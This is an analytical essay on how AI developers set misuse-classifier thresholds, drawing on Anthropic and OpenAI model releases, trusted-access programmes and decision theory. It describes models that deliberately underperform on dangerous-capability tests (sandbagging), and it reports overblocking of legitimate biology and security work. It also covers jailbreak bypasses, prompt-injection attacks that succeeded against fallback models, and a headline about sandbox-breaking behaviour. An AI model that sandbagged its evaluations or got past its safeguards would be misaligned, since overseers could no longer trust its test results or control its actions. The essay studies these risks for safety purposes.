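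Anthropic's own tests also support the split. When models had to find and exploit new flaws in open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 reached the highest level of exploitation on 17 targets and Opus 5 on only four. Opus 5 was already public and allowed searches for flaws in source code, so letting Fable 5.1 do them too added little uplift, whereas letting it write exploits would have added a lot. A split like this follows from the threshold rule when capability grows unevenly across tasks.

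The new scope also changed what counted as a bypass, so jailbreak counts from before and after the change can't be compared. In September, the security company Gray Swan got Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws in source code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic's policy permitted both. If the Amazon researchers had also been working from source code, much of what they extracted in June would have been allowed less than three months later.

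### A weaker model behind the same biology filter

Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards for Fable 5.1, but the new model was less reliable at refusing on its own. The LessWrong review cites Anthropic's test of long conversations about biological weapons, run without the classifiers. The share of conversations handled safely fell from 94% to 73% for developers using the model directly, without Anthropic's standard instructions, and from 92% to 89% in the Claude app, which adds those instructions.

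A request that gets past the classifier does harm only if the model answers it. On the developers' version of the test, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 6% to 27%, so the average miss became about four and a half times as likely to lead to an unsafe answer. If everything else stayed the same, the harm from a miss would grow by that factor and the best threshold would fall by about the same factor. In the app, the share rose only from 8% to 11%. Anthropic's other production safeguards reduce the effect, but a developer should still recheck its threshold when the main model's refusals change, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

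### What changed in November

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another upgrade on 9 November. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60% in computer security and 40% in biology. If nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been in security to produce an overall fall of 55%.

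Combining the announced reductions gives a rough estimate of the total change. Biology blocks fell by 85% in August and by another 40% in November, leaving about 9% of the June level. Security blocks fell by about 60% twice, leaving about 16% of the level before Fable 5.1. The tests covered different models and products, so these totals could be quite inaccurate.

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, because so few blocked requests are harmful. If the filter in the earlier example stopped catching harmful requests altogether, its total blocks would fall by less than 2%. The drop also doesn't show which kind of change Anthropic made.

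The case for allowing source code searches may also have weakened. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%. A security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tested missed one in six of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. If Fable 5.2 allows the same searches as Fable 5.1, it now gives the public more help that other models can't match. Allowing those searches may still be right because defenders get that help too, but no longer on the grounds that Opus 5 is nearly as good.

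### What users complained about

The biology filters attracted the most ridicule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the overblocking had become a running joke by August, with one observer quipping that Fable 5 wouldn't explain how babies are made. It also reported that harmless requests sometimes stopped a session in the middle of a task, which was a more disruptive problem. *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reported mixed reactions from developers to the July relaunch.

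Some people who worked on security had no trouble with the filters. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model tried to fix 200 vulnerabilities in the software security company's test and was never blocked, which suggests that the true block rate for similar work is probably below 1.5%. Anthropic had meant to allow patching from the start, so the filters could still have heavily overblocked other work, such as the coding tasks in Mercor's test. By September, Mowshowitz considered false alarms rare enough that users could ignore the classifiers unless their requests were borderline.

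He also raised two complaints that a looser threshold wouldn't fix. Security requests on Fable 5.1 still fell back to Opus 4.8 rather than the better Opus 5, so he switched to Opus 5 himself whenever he expected a block. Opus 4.8 is also easier to attack through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or document that it will read. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, every successful injection in coding work hit a fallback model. In web browsing, 21 of the 29 successful attacks hit a fallback model, and 20 of those 21 hit Opus 4.8.

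A false alarm can therefore give an honest user worse help and also make them less safe. Mowshowitz suggests letting users choose a failed request over a fallback, or falling back to Opus 5. Either would be better, though a stronger fallback would also help attackers more. CyberScoop noted at launch that even Opus 4.8 gives users impressive, though not unique, help with dual-use security work.

Opus 4.8 was still the security fallback in November. As Fable models improve and the fallback stays the same, honest users lose more with each false alarm. Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer security requests than its predecessor, but the total loss to users has probably fallen by less than 60%.

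### Was it right to release early behind broad filters?

Anthropic argues that broad filters let it release Fable 5 weeks or months before it could have built precise ones. Most people never ask about virology or exploits, and they got the new model straight away. Biologists whose harmless questions the filters sent to Opus 4.8 in June were no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, because they could already use Opus 4.8.

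Releasing Fable 5 early gave the public about 40 more days with the model than waiting for the August biology classifier would have. That classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, but the model was offline for 19 of them. Early release may also have brought the better classifiers forward, because customers' use of the model produced false alarms for Anthropic to find. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days, partly for this purpose.

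But early release also exposed the public to whatever the filters missed. In June, Anthropic's automated attacker got past the filters 5.4% of the time, though on mostly simple tasks, and the company thought perfect protection was probably impossible. Whether 40 days of access was worth that risk depends on how much harm a miss does, which Anthropic hasn't estimated publicly.

The comparison with a delayed launch also no longer justifies a crude filter once a better one is feasible. From then on, each harmless request that the old filter blocks is a real loss. Otherwise, a developer could use the same argument to launch every model behind crude filters and never improve them. Anthropic improved its biology filters within two months and its computer security filters within three, even though its models kept getting more capable.

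Overall, the early release looks defensible, and most of the later steps fit the threshold rule. Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology while its classifier was weak, then unblocked much of it when the classifier improved. In computer security, it widened its margin as the model got better at writing exploits, but allowed the model to search for flaws when a public model could do so almost as well. The July retraining fits the rule least well, because it increased false alarms to block answers that weaker models could already give.

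The record is weakest on misses, the harmful requests that the filters fail to block. Outsiders can see how much the biology filter has been loosened for honest users, but not how much the loosening has helped attackers. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran the same attacker against the old and new filters and reported both results. It could do the same for each biology update by testing both versions on a fixed set of harmful requests and publishing only the two miss rates, which would tell attackers very little.

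## How should uncertainty about a model's abilities affect the threshold?

Anthropic had to set Fable 5's filters without knowing how much the model could help someone build a weapon. Other developers are in the same position at launch, because uplift trials are slow and leave wide margins of error. If developers set the threshold for the model's most likely level of ability, it can be far too loose.

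Suppose B = 1, and the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that H is 999 and a 10% chance that it is 99,900, because the model may have an ability that testing didn't reveal. The expected harm from a miss is

0.9 × 999 + 0.1 × 99,900 ≈ 10,889

The best threshold is therefore 1/10,890, or about 0.009%. This is about eleven times stricter than the 0.1% that would be right for the most likely case, because the unlikely case accounts for 92% of the expected harm.

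The developer has to average the harms rather than the thresholds. The best threshold would be 0.1% if the developer knew that H was 999, and 0.001% if it knew that H was 99,900. A weighted average of those two thresholds is 0.09%, which is almost as loose as the 0.1% it would use if it ignored the more dangerous case.

The next table shows how the best threshold depends on the probability of the dangerous case.

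| Chance that H is 99,900 | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.009% |
| 50% | 0.002% |
| 100% | 0.001% |

A 1% chance that the model has the ability is enough to halve the threshold, while going from a 50% chance to certainty only halves it again. So when setting a filter, whether the developer can rule the ability out matters much more than whether the model probably has it.

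The developer should average the benefit in the same way. If the hidden ability would also make answers five times as valuable to harmless users, the expected B is 1.4 and the threshold is about 0.013%.

### When wider uncertainty makes no difference

How uncertainty about a model's abilities should affect the threshold depends on how harm rises with capability. Uncertainty alone is no reason to tighten it, so two developers with the same expected H should choose the same threshold, even if one is far less sure of the figure.

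Suppose harm grows tenfold with every ten points on some scale of ability. If H is 999 at a score of 50, it is about 100 at 40 and 9,990 at 60. A developer that thinks 40 and 60 are equally likely has an expected H of about 5,045, so its threshold should be 0.02%, five times stricter than if it knew the score was 50. Harm rises faster at higher scores, so the chance of a higher score adds more expected harm than the chance of a lower score removes. The threshold would stay at 0.1% if harm rose in a straight line, because the two effects would cancel out, or if the benefit to harmless users grew as steeply as the harm.

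The result is less obvious if harm grows in jumps, as OpenAI's risk tiers suggest. Suppose H is 999 below a score of 60 and 99,900 above it, and the developer's estimate has a bell-shaped error.

| Estimated score | Standard error | Chance of being above 60 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | 16% | 0.006% |
| 55 | 10 | 31% | 0.003% |
| 65 | 5 | 84% | 0.0012% |
| 65 | 10 | 69% | 0.0014% |

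Greater uncertainty about a model's abilities is a good reason to tighten the filter when the model seems to fall just short of a dangerous level. When the developer already treats the model as dangerous, greater uncertainty calls for a slightly looser filter, because the model may turn out to be less dangerous than it looks.

### When the probabilities are guesses

The 10% is open to question, and statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for people who don't trust their own probabilities. To compare these rules, we can add a third filter to the two in the earlier example of 10 million requests. The third filter catches three more harmful requests but blocks 200,000 harmless ones. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been.

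| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Loss if H = 999 | Loss if H = 99,900 | Expected loss | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser filter | 6 | 2,500 | 8,494 | 601,900 | 67,835 | 202,100 |
| Stricter filter | 5 | 5,000 | 9,995 | 504,500 | 59,446 | 104,700 |
| Very strict filter | 2 | 200,000 | 201,998 | 399,800 | 221,778 | 193,504 |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,999,900 | 9,999,900 | 9,999,900 | 9,999,900 | 9,991,406 |

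A developer that considers only the most likely case chooses the looser filter. One that minimises expected loss chooses the stricter filter.

Minimax, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is the very strict filter. Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 minimising the greatest possible regret instead, which again favours the stricter filter. The very strict filter has a large possible regret because it would block almost 200,000 harmless requests for very little benefit if H turned out to be 999.

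The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version of the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under it, the developer can't choose the looser filter merely because nobody has proved the model dangerous, but it still has to decide how strict to be. A strong version forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Only blocking everything would meet that standard, because every other filter in the table misses something.

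The usual objection to worst-case rules is that they give too little weight to the harm done by blocking. A developer using minimax would accept 195,000 extra false alarms to catch three more harmful requests, whether the dangerous case had a 10% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. The choice also depends on which scenarios the developer considers. If it adds one in which a miss does more than about 4.9 million times the damage of a false alarm, minimax leads it to block everything. Minimising regret does the same above about 9.9 million. Such ratios are plausible, since Righetti's central figure and a 10-cent false alarm gave a ratio of 10 million.

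The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry their own risks. A filter that delays a treatment may lead to deaths, so the developer can't show that blocking is safe either.

Expected loss is the better guide here, and it requires a less precise probability estimate than critics tend to assume. The stricter of these filters has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of the dangerous case is between about 1.5% and 65%. Two experts who put that chance at 3% and 50% should therefore choose the same filter. A developer can calculate the range where the stricter filter is better before debating the probability. Minimising regret is a reasonable check when nobody will defend even a range of probabilities.

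### Why a low test score may mislead

Testing may not settle what a model can do, because a low score can mean that the testers failed to bring out an ability the model has, which researchers call under-elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but attackers have much more time than testers and can share whatever works.

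Safety training can also lower a model's test scores. Even the version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had trained not to refuse still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. Anthropic believes this made no significant difference to its conclusions.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow instructions to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called unprompted sandbagging very unlikely in its own test models and found no clear evidence of it. But Anthropic also said that sandbagging is hard to test for directly in many subjects, and described its audit of the model's general behaviour as weak, indirect evidence.

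Further training may help reveal abilities that a model hides. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Training them further on a few high-quality examples often recovered the hidden ability. This method may be harder to apply to weapons, where good examples are scarce and dangerous to write. A model that was actively resisting might also behave differently.

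A developer can account for misleading test scores when it calculates the threshold. Suppose a test gives a high score to 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If the developer starts with a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, a low score reduces that chance to about 1.2%, and the best threshold loosens from 0.009% to 0.047%. If poor elicitation means the test catches only 60% of dangerous models, a low score reduces the chance only to about 4.5%, and the best threshold is 0.018%. A developer that assumes the test catches 90% when it catches only 60% will therefore set its threshold about two and a half times too high.

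Tests also become less informative as models improve. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### What a better test is worth

Better information has value only if it could change the decision. In the table above, the developer's best choice has an expected loss of 59,446. If the developer could learn the true value of H first, it would use the looser filter nine times out of ten and the very strict one otherwise, for an expected loss of 47,625. Perfect information would therefore reduce the expected loss by the equivalent of about 11,800 false alarms per 10 million requests. For a developer with a billion requests a year and a $5 loss from each false alarm, that reduction is worth about $5.9 million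 a year.

Real tests are worth much less. The test that catches 90% of dangerous models would prevent about 1,100 false alarms per 10 million requests, saving roughly $550,000 a year. The version that elicits the model's abilities poorly is worth nothing, because the stricter filter is best whether the score is low (a 4.5% chance that the model is dangerous) or high (a 57% chance). Money spent on that version would be better spent on proper elicitation.

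In nine cases out of ten, this developer will discover that H was 999 and that its initial threshold of 0.009% was eleven times too strict. In the tenth, it will discover that the threshold should have been nine times stricter. The initial threshold will usually look like a mistake later, even though it was right given what the developer knew at the time. So a developer that keeps loosening its filters after launch wasn't necessarily too cautious to begin with.

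### ASL-3: acting before the evidence was in

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. At the time, its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 included stronger security against theft of the model, along with classifiers that initially covered only biological weapons. A model needed ASL-3 unless Anthropic had determined that it was far enough from being able to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction.

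Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied these safeguards to Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic could not rule out the need, because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. The company also wanted practice with the safeguards before they became essential.

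One of its experiments shows why the case was hard to settle. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic treated it as the sign that a model needed ASL-3 if participants with Claude scored 2.8 times as high as those without it.

| Group | Average score | Multiple of the score without Claude | Multiple at the top of the error range |
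|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1.0 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The last column ignores any error in the 25%, but it still separates the two models as Anthropic did. Opus 4's error range reached 2.8, though its average was lower, and Anthropic gave it the stronger safeguards. Anthropic kept the weaker safeguards for Sonnet 4, whose whole range was below 2.8. A developer that looked only at averages would have treated the two models alike. The trial is also a limited guide to H, because every participant who used Opus 4 still made mistakes that would have stopped the plan from working.

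Like the expected-harm rule, this policy responds to even a small chance of danger, but its response is all or nothing. It would classify a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous and one with a 95% chance both as ASL-3. With the harms used above, the expected-harm rule would set a threshold of about 0.034% for the first model and one about 32 times stricter for the second.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove Opus 4's ASL-3 safeguards if the model turned out not to need them. Nine months later, it still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk the model posed, partly because nobody knew how skilled attackers would be and experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on skill. By then, Anthropic required ASL-3 for every model at least as capable as Opus 4. It hadn't repeated the uplift trial on its latest model, Opus 4.6, because it reserved these expensive trials for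 weaker models that might not need ASL-3. That makes sense if the trial is only used to decide whether a model gets ASL-3, but less sense if the result could also help decide how strict the filter should be.

OpenAI had a similar doubt about Astra. It slowed the model's release in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, and later rated the model Critical.

### CB-1 and CB-2

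Anthropic now uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. A CB-2 model can substitute for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model. The automated tests did little to show whether it is one. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Another test required it to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA suppliers' screening and assemble into a virus. It met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses, but Anthropic doubts that this test is a good measure of real success and plans to drop it.

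The company is more confident that the model falls short of CB-2, because the model had few new ideas and judged strategy poorly. It still kept Fable 5's restrictions on dual-use biology research for Fable 5.1. Setting stricter filters for a model judged to be below the level is consistent with minimising expected harm. A capable team with a new weapon could do far more damage than with a known one, so even a small chance that the judgment is wrong can account for most of the expected harm.

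Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but objected that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have changed the verdict. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they couldn't have finished a task on bacteria-infecting viruses within 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The first two results suggest that the model helps substantially, while the feasibility scores suggest that its abilities are still limited. Without a limit set in advance, a developer can always describe the next increase as modest.

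### The case for starting strict

A developer can change a threshold within days, but it can't take back an answer or undo an epidemic. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed such choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A planner who builds on a wilderness now, instead of waiting to learn more about its value, gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Even a planner who isn't averse to risk should therefore require more than a positive expected return from an irreversible project. The value of keeping the choice open is now called option value.

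Irreversibility alone doesn't justify an extra penalty on misses, because H should already include all the lasting damage. Option value also matters, but only if the developer expects to learn something and the answer can wait.

Suppose the developer will find out in a month whether H is 999 or 99,900, and a month's delay would cost an honest user 10% of the benefit. The developer can answer now or hold the request back and answer it later if H proves to be 999. With p as the chance that the request is harmful, answering now has an expected value of

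(1 − p) − 10,889p

and waiting has an expected value of

0.9 × [0.9(1 − p) − 999p]

The two are equal when p is about 0.0019%, so the developer should hold any riskier request for a month. This threshold is nearly five times stricter than the 0.009% it would use if it had to either answer immediately or refuse permanently.

For a doctor who needs an answer today, a delay is no better than a refusal, and the threshold stays at 0.009%. A death caused by withholding an answer is also irreversible. The argument for starting with a strict threshold is therefore strongest for long research projects and weakest for urgent questions.

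### What a strict filter hides

Arrow and Fisher's planner learns about the wilderness by waiting, but a developer may learn some things only by letting the model answer. In those cases, the argument for waiting weakens or even reverses. Banks have the same problem with loans, because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

Reviewers can still learn something from blocked requests by reading them. But to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.009% of them are harmful, they have to check about 33,000 without finding a harmful one. A developer with a billion requests a year could collect that many in about seven weeks from those that the stricter filter in the table blocks and the looser one allows. Reading them all would take a lot of work, and the reviewers would have to recognise well-disguised harmful requests.

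The developer can't see how much the answers would have helped. Blocked traffic also understates how many people would use a looser filter, because honest biologists may leave after a few refusals. To learn more, the developer could answer a random 1% of the requests in that band. For every 10 million requests overall, this would release about 25 harmless answers and add 0.01 expected misses, with an expected harm equal to about 109 false alarms. The net loss would equal about 84 false alarms, which is modest for the information gained if the developer intends to use it. The developer shouldn't run such an experiment on requests that are much more likely to be harmful.

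A strict start can also become permanent through neglect. An employee who loosens a filter may get the blame for an attack, but nobody gets the blame for leaving it alone. Anthropic introduced Opus 4's safeguards as a precaution it might remove, and they later became the standard for every comparable model. That may have been the right outcome, since the models kept improving, but nobody established whether Opus 4 itself needed them. Anthropic did loosen Fable 5's biology filter within two months, after it had blocked so much that the errors were impossible to ignore. A moderately overcautious filter is more likely to stay in place because its errors are easier to overlook.

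### A rule for revising the threshold

Before launch, a developer can write down what would make it change the threshold, so that it neither rushes a change nor neglects a needed one. It should record the probability of the dangerous case, its estimates of B and H, and the range of probabilities over which its chosen filter is best. The following rule uses 90 days as an example.

| Trigger | Evidence | Response |
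|---|---|---|
| A tester uncovers a dangerous ability that earlier tests missed | One result that a second tester can reproduce | Tighten within days, then investigate further |
| New models reach the top of a test | Scores that leave no room to register an improvement | Stop using the test as a reason to loosen |
| A new trial finds little uplift | Strong elicitation, and an error range that stays wholly below the dangerous level | Recalculate the probability and loosen to match |
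| A retrained classifier is ready | Miss rates for the old and new versions against the same attackers | Move to the best point on the new curve |
| 90 days pass | Fresh estimates of B, H and the probabilities | End any extra strictness, or renew it with a stated reason |

Tightening the threshold requires less evidence than loosening it because the developer can reverse a tightening more easily. This difference could make the filter stricter and stricter over time. The expiry date stops that from happening, and it should apply to emergency changes as well as the launch settings.

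When a temporary threshold expires, the developer should replace it with one that accounts for uncertainty about the model's abilities, not the one for the most likely case. Suppose the developer launched at 0.0019% because it expected to learn more within a month. If 90 days pass and no useful evidence is on the way, it no longer has a reason to wait and should raise the threshold to 0.009%, which still reflects the 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Only new evidence about the model, its users or the classifier would justify raising it further.

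The rule will be under most pressure just before a launch, when a model has met a trigger that the company believes was set in the wrong place. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that developers must be able to relax their rules on good evidence, since otherwise nobody would dare write strict ones. But he thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher than it is now, especially when a company changes a rule in response to a pending event. A developer could meet this concern by applying any change to the triggers only from its next model onwards. It would sometimes have to keep a filter for 90 days despite considering it too strict, but that is tolerable for the sake of a rule that people can rely on.

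## Should verified users face a looser threshold?

If attackers are much rarer among users whose identity and work the developer has verified, a suspicious score on a verified user's request is less likely to indicate an attack, so these users should face a looser threshold. Developers call this trusted access.

In the running example, where a miss does 999 times as much damage as a false alarm, the developer blocks a request when its likelihood ratio exceeds (B/H) × (1 − π)/π, which is about 100. Suppose verification cuts the harmful share of requests a hundredfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million. The cutoff rises to (1/999) × 9,999,999, or about 10,000. The developer still blocks any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, but now needs evidence a hundred times stronger to put a request above that level.

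The original filter isn't worth running for these users. Over 10 million of their requests, it would block about 5,000 harmless ones and catch an average of 0.95 harmful ones. That would prevent only enough harm to offset about 950 of the false alarms.

Verified users often get more capable tools as well as a looser filter. If the tools make a miss ten times as harmful, H is 9,990 and the cutoff falls to about 1,000, so the loosening shrinks from a hundredfold to tenfold. The original filter becomes worth running again, because catching those 0.95 harmful requests now prevents as much harm as about 9,500 false alarms cause.

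Professionals' harmless requests also look more suspicious than other people's. Companies pay penetration testers, for example, to break into their systems. Suppose half of all harmful requests score above 0.8, compared with 5% of testers' harmless requests and 0.05% of the public's. A score above 0.8 is then 1,000 times as common among harmful requests as among the public's harmless ones, but only ten times as common as among testers' harmless ones. A developer that measures false alarms only on public traffic will therefore block testers far too often.

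However, a hundredfold reduction is a demanding assumption. It means that if a fifth of harmless requests come from verified users, no more than 0.2% of harmful requests can. Verification can also raise the base rate of harmful requests among unverified users. If 90% of harmless requests in some subject moved into the programme and nearly all the attackers stayed outside, the base rate outside would rise tenfold. The right cutoff there would then fall from 100 to about 10, making the filter stricter for everyone who can't join.

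### Why one threshold fails

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how GPT-5.5 responds differently to the same request depending on whether the user is verified. The user asks for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. It still won't run the exploit against a live address. OpenAI reserves that ability for a smaller group using GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less.

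Suppose defenders send 9,990 requests like this and attackers send ten, all with the same score. With a single threshold, the developer must either answer them all or block them all. Verification lets it answer only verified users, who in this example include 80% of the defenders and, by mistake, 5% of the attackers. The table shows the total loss for each policy, starting from B = 1 and H = 999.

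| Policy | Original model | Harm and benefit both ten times larger | Only harm ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block everyone | 9,990 | 99,900 | 9,990 |
| Answer everyone | 9,990 | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Answer verified users only | about 2,500 | about 25,000 | about 7,000 |

When harm and benefit both grow tenfold, verification saves about 75,000 instead of 7,500, while checking a passport costs the same. The case for trusted access therefore grows with capability, provided defenders gain as well as attackers. If harm grows tenfold but benefit stays the same, the saving shrinks to about 3,000. Once harm alone has grown more than sixteenfold, the few attackers who pass verification do more damage than the verified defenders gain, so the developer should block these requests for everyone, even the most carefully vetted users.

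### The cyber programmes in late 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), while OpenAI added new tiers to a programme it wanted to make widely available. By October, both companies had tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three, and OpenAI now has two, under the name Daybreak.

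| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | Work it allows | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Identity or business registration, the applicant's security work, login security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | No default limit |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Also background checks, controlled devices and evidence of past testing | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Up to 75 per organisation |
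| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Also an in-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Up to 25 per organisation |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Identity, intended use and risk | Malware analysis, incident response, testing patches | No published limit |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | The same, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Advanced security tests, controlled research on flaws | No published limit |

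According to SecurityBrief Asia, OpenAI says thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces use Daybreak. Anthropic's page gives limits for each organisation but no total.

Neither company removes every filter. In all three tiers, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also keeps users' data to monitor for misuse, and by default people review what its automated systems flag. In May, OpenAI was still blocking verified defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. Both companies warn approved users that the filters may still block some legitimate work.

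Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, its original scheme for Mythos, by how much damage an attack on their software could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join the first 50 or so. Each new member had to meet security requirements. For most, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The first members had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Glasswing members can now move into Specialized Access without a new review for current models.

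OpenAI makes a looser threshold harder to get as its models become more capable. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI rated High for computer security. On Astra, which it rated Critical, Blue users get fewer refusals only if their organisation also has Red approval. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue has no effect, and users need Red to get fewer refusals.

The threshold rule supports the direction of this change but not its last step. A miss on GPT-6.2 Astra presumably does about as much harm whether or not the user has Blue approval, so if attackers are rarer among Blue users, their filter should still be somewhat looser than the public's. OpenAI may worry that looser access to its best model would lead more attackers to buy false identities and enter the easier tier. It may also find a few settings simpler to run than a separate one for every model and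 tier.

### Biology programmes

Anthropic also promised biologists trusted access, because Fable 5 still blocked their professional work after the August update. Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists this programme and the cyber one as the ways to get Anthropic's most capable model.

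In June, Anthropic had planned to start with a small number of researchers, who would use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry filters but with its cyber filters on. The cyber programme similarly keeps the biology filters on. Separating the two makes sense, because proof that someone runs a respectable virology laboratory is weak evidence of what they would do with an exploit.

OpenAI announced a special access programme for life scientists alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. It offered vetted institutions a less restricted model for work such as biodefence, but still blocked help with making weapons.

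### Stolen and borrowed accounts

A single stolen account can undo most of what verification achieves. Suppose a programme has 10,000 users who each send 1,000 requests a year, or 10 million in total. At the hoped-for base rate of one in 10 million, one of those requests would be harmful. If an attacker takes over one account and sends 100 harmful requests, the rate rises to about one in 100,000, the same as the public's.

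This is why the programmes check login security as well as people. From 15 December, Anthropic requires even its lowest tier to use phishing-resistant logins and to stop using long-lived API keys (the passwords that let software call the model). Red Team Access also requires controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. The programmes restrict sharing too. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit, and OpenAI bans customers from reselling or passing on Daybreak access.

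Monitoring limits the damage when these measures fail. If the developer closed the stolen account after ten harmful requests instead of 100, the year's base rate would be about one in a million, still a tenth of the public's.

Outsiders have little evidence about how often such failures happen. Anthropic's and OpenAI's pages describe the conditions of access but don't give the number of accounts that attackers have taken over or that the companies have removed. Even if 2,000 accounts went a year without misuse, a developer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 670 is misused each year. That wouldn't rule out a rate of one in 10,000, which was enough to erase the benefit in the example.

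### Insiders and states

A background check can't show what an employee will do later. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He would have passed most tests of identity and purpose.

Righetti's estimates suggest that credentials can even indicate higher risk. In his scenario, a biology PhD is about 15 times as likely to attempt an attack as someone without a science or engineering degree. Biologists ask so many legitimate questions that the harmful share of their requests may still be low, but a developer shouldn't assume that share is a hundred times lower because its users have doctorates. Verification probably helps more by attaching a name to each account, since a person who has handed over a passport has more reason to fear getting caught.

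Anthropic's checks for red teams address some of this risk. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. A dishonest employee could still lie to the model about having that approval, so Anthropic has to rely on its own monitoring and the employer's.

States are harder to exclude because a government weapons programme can work through a real university with real scientists, so confirming that the institution exists doesn't help much. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes, and it warns that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

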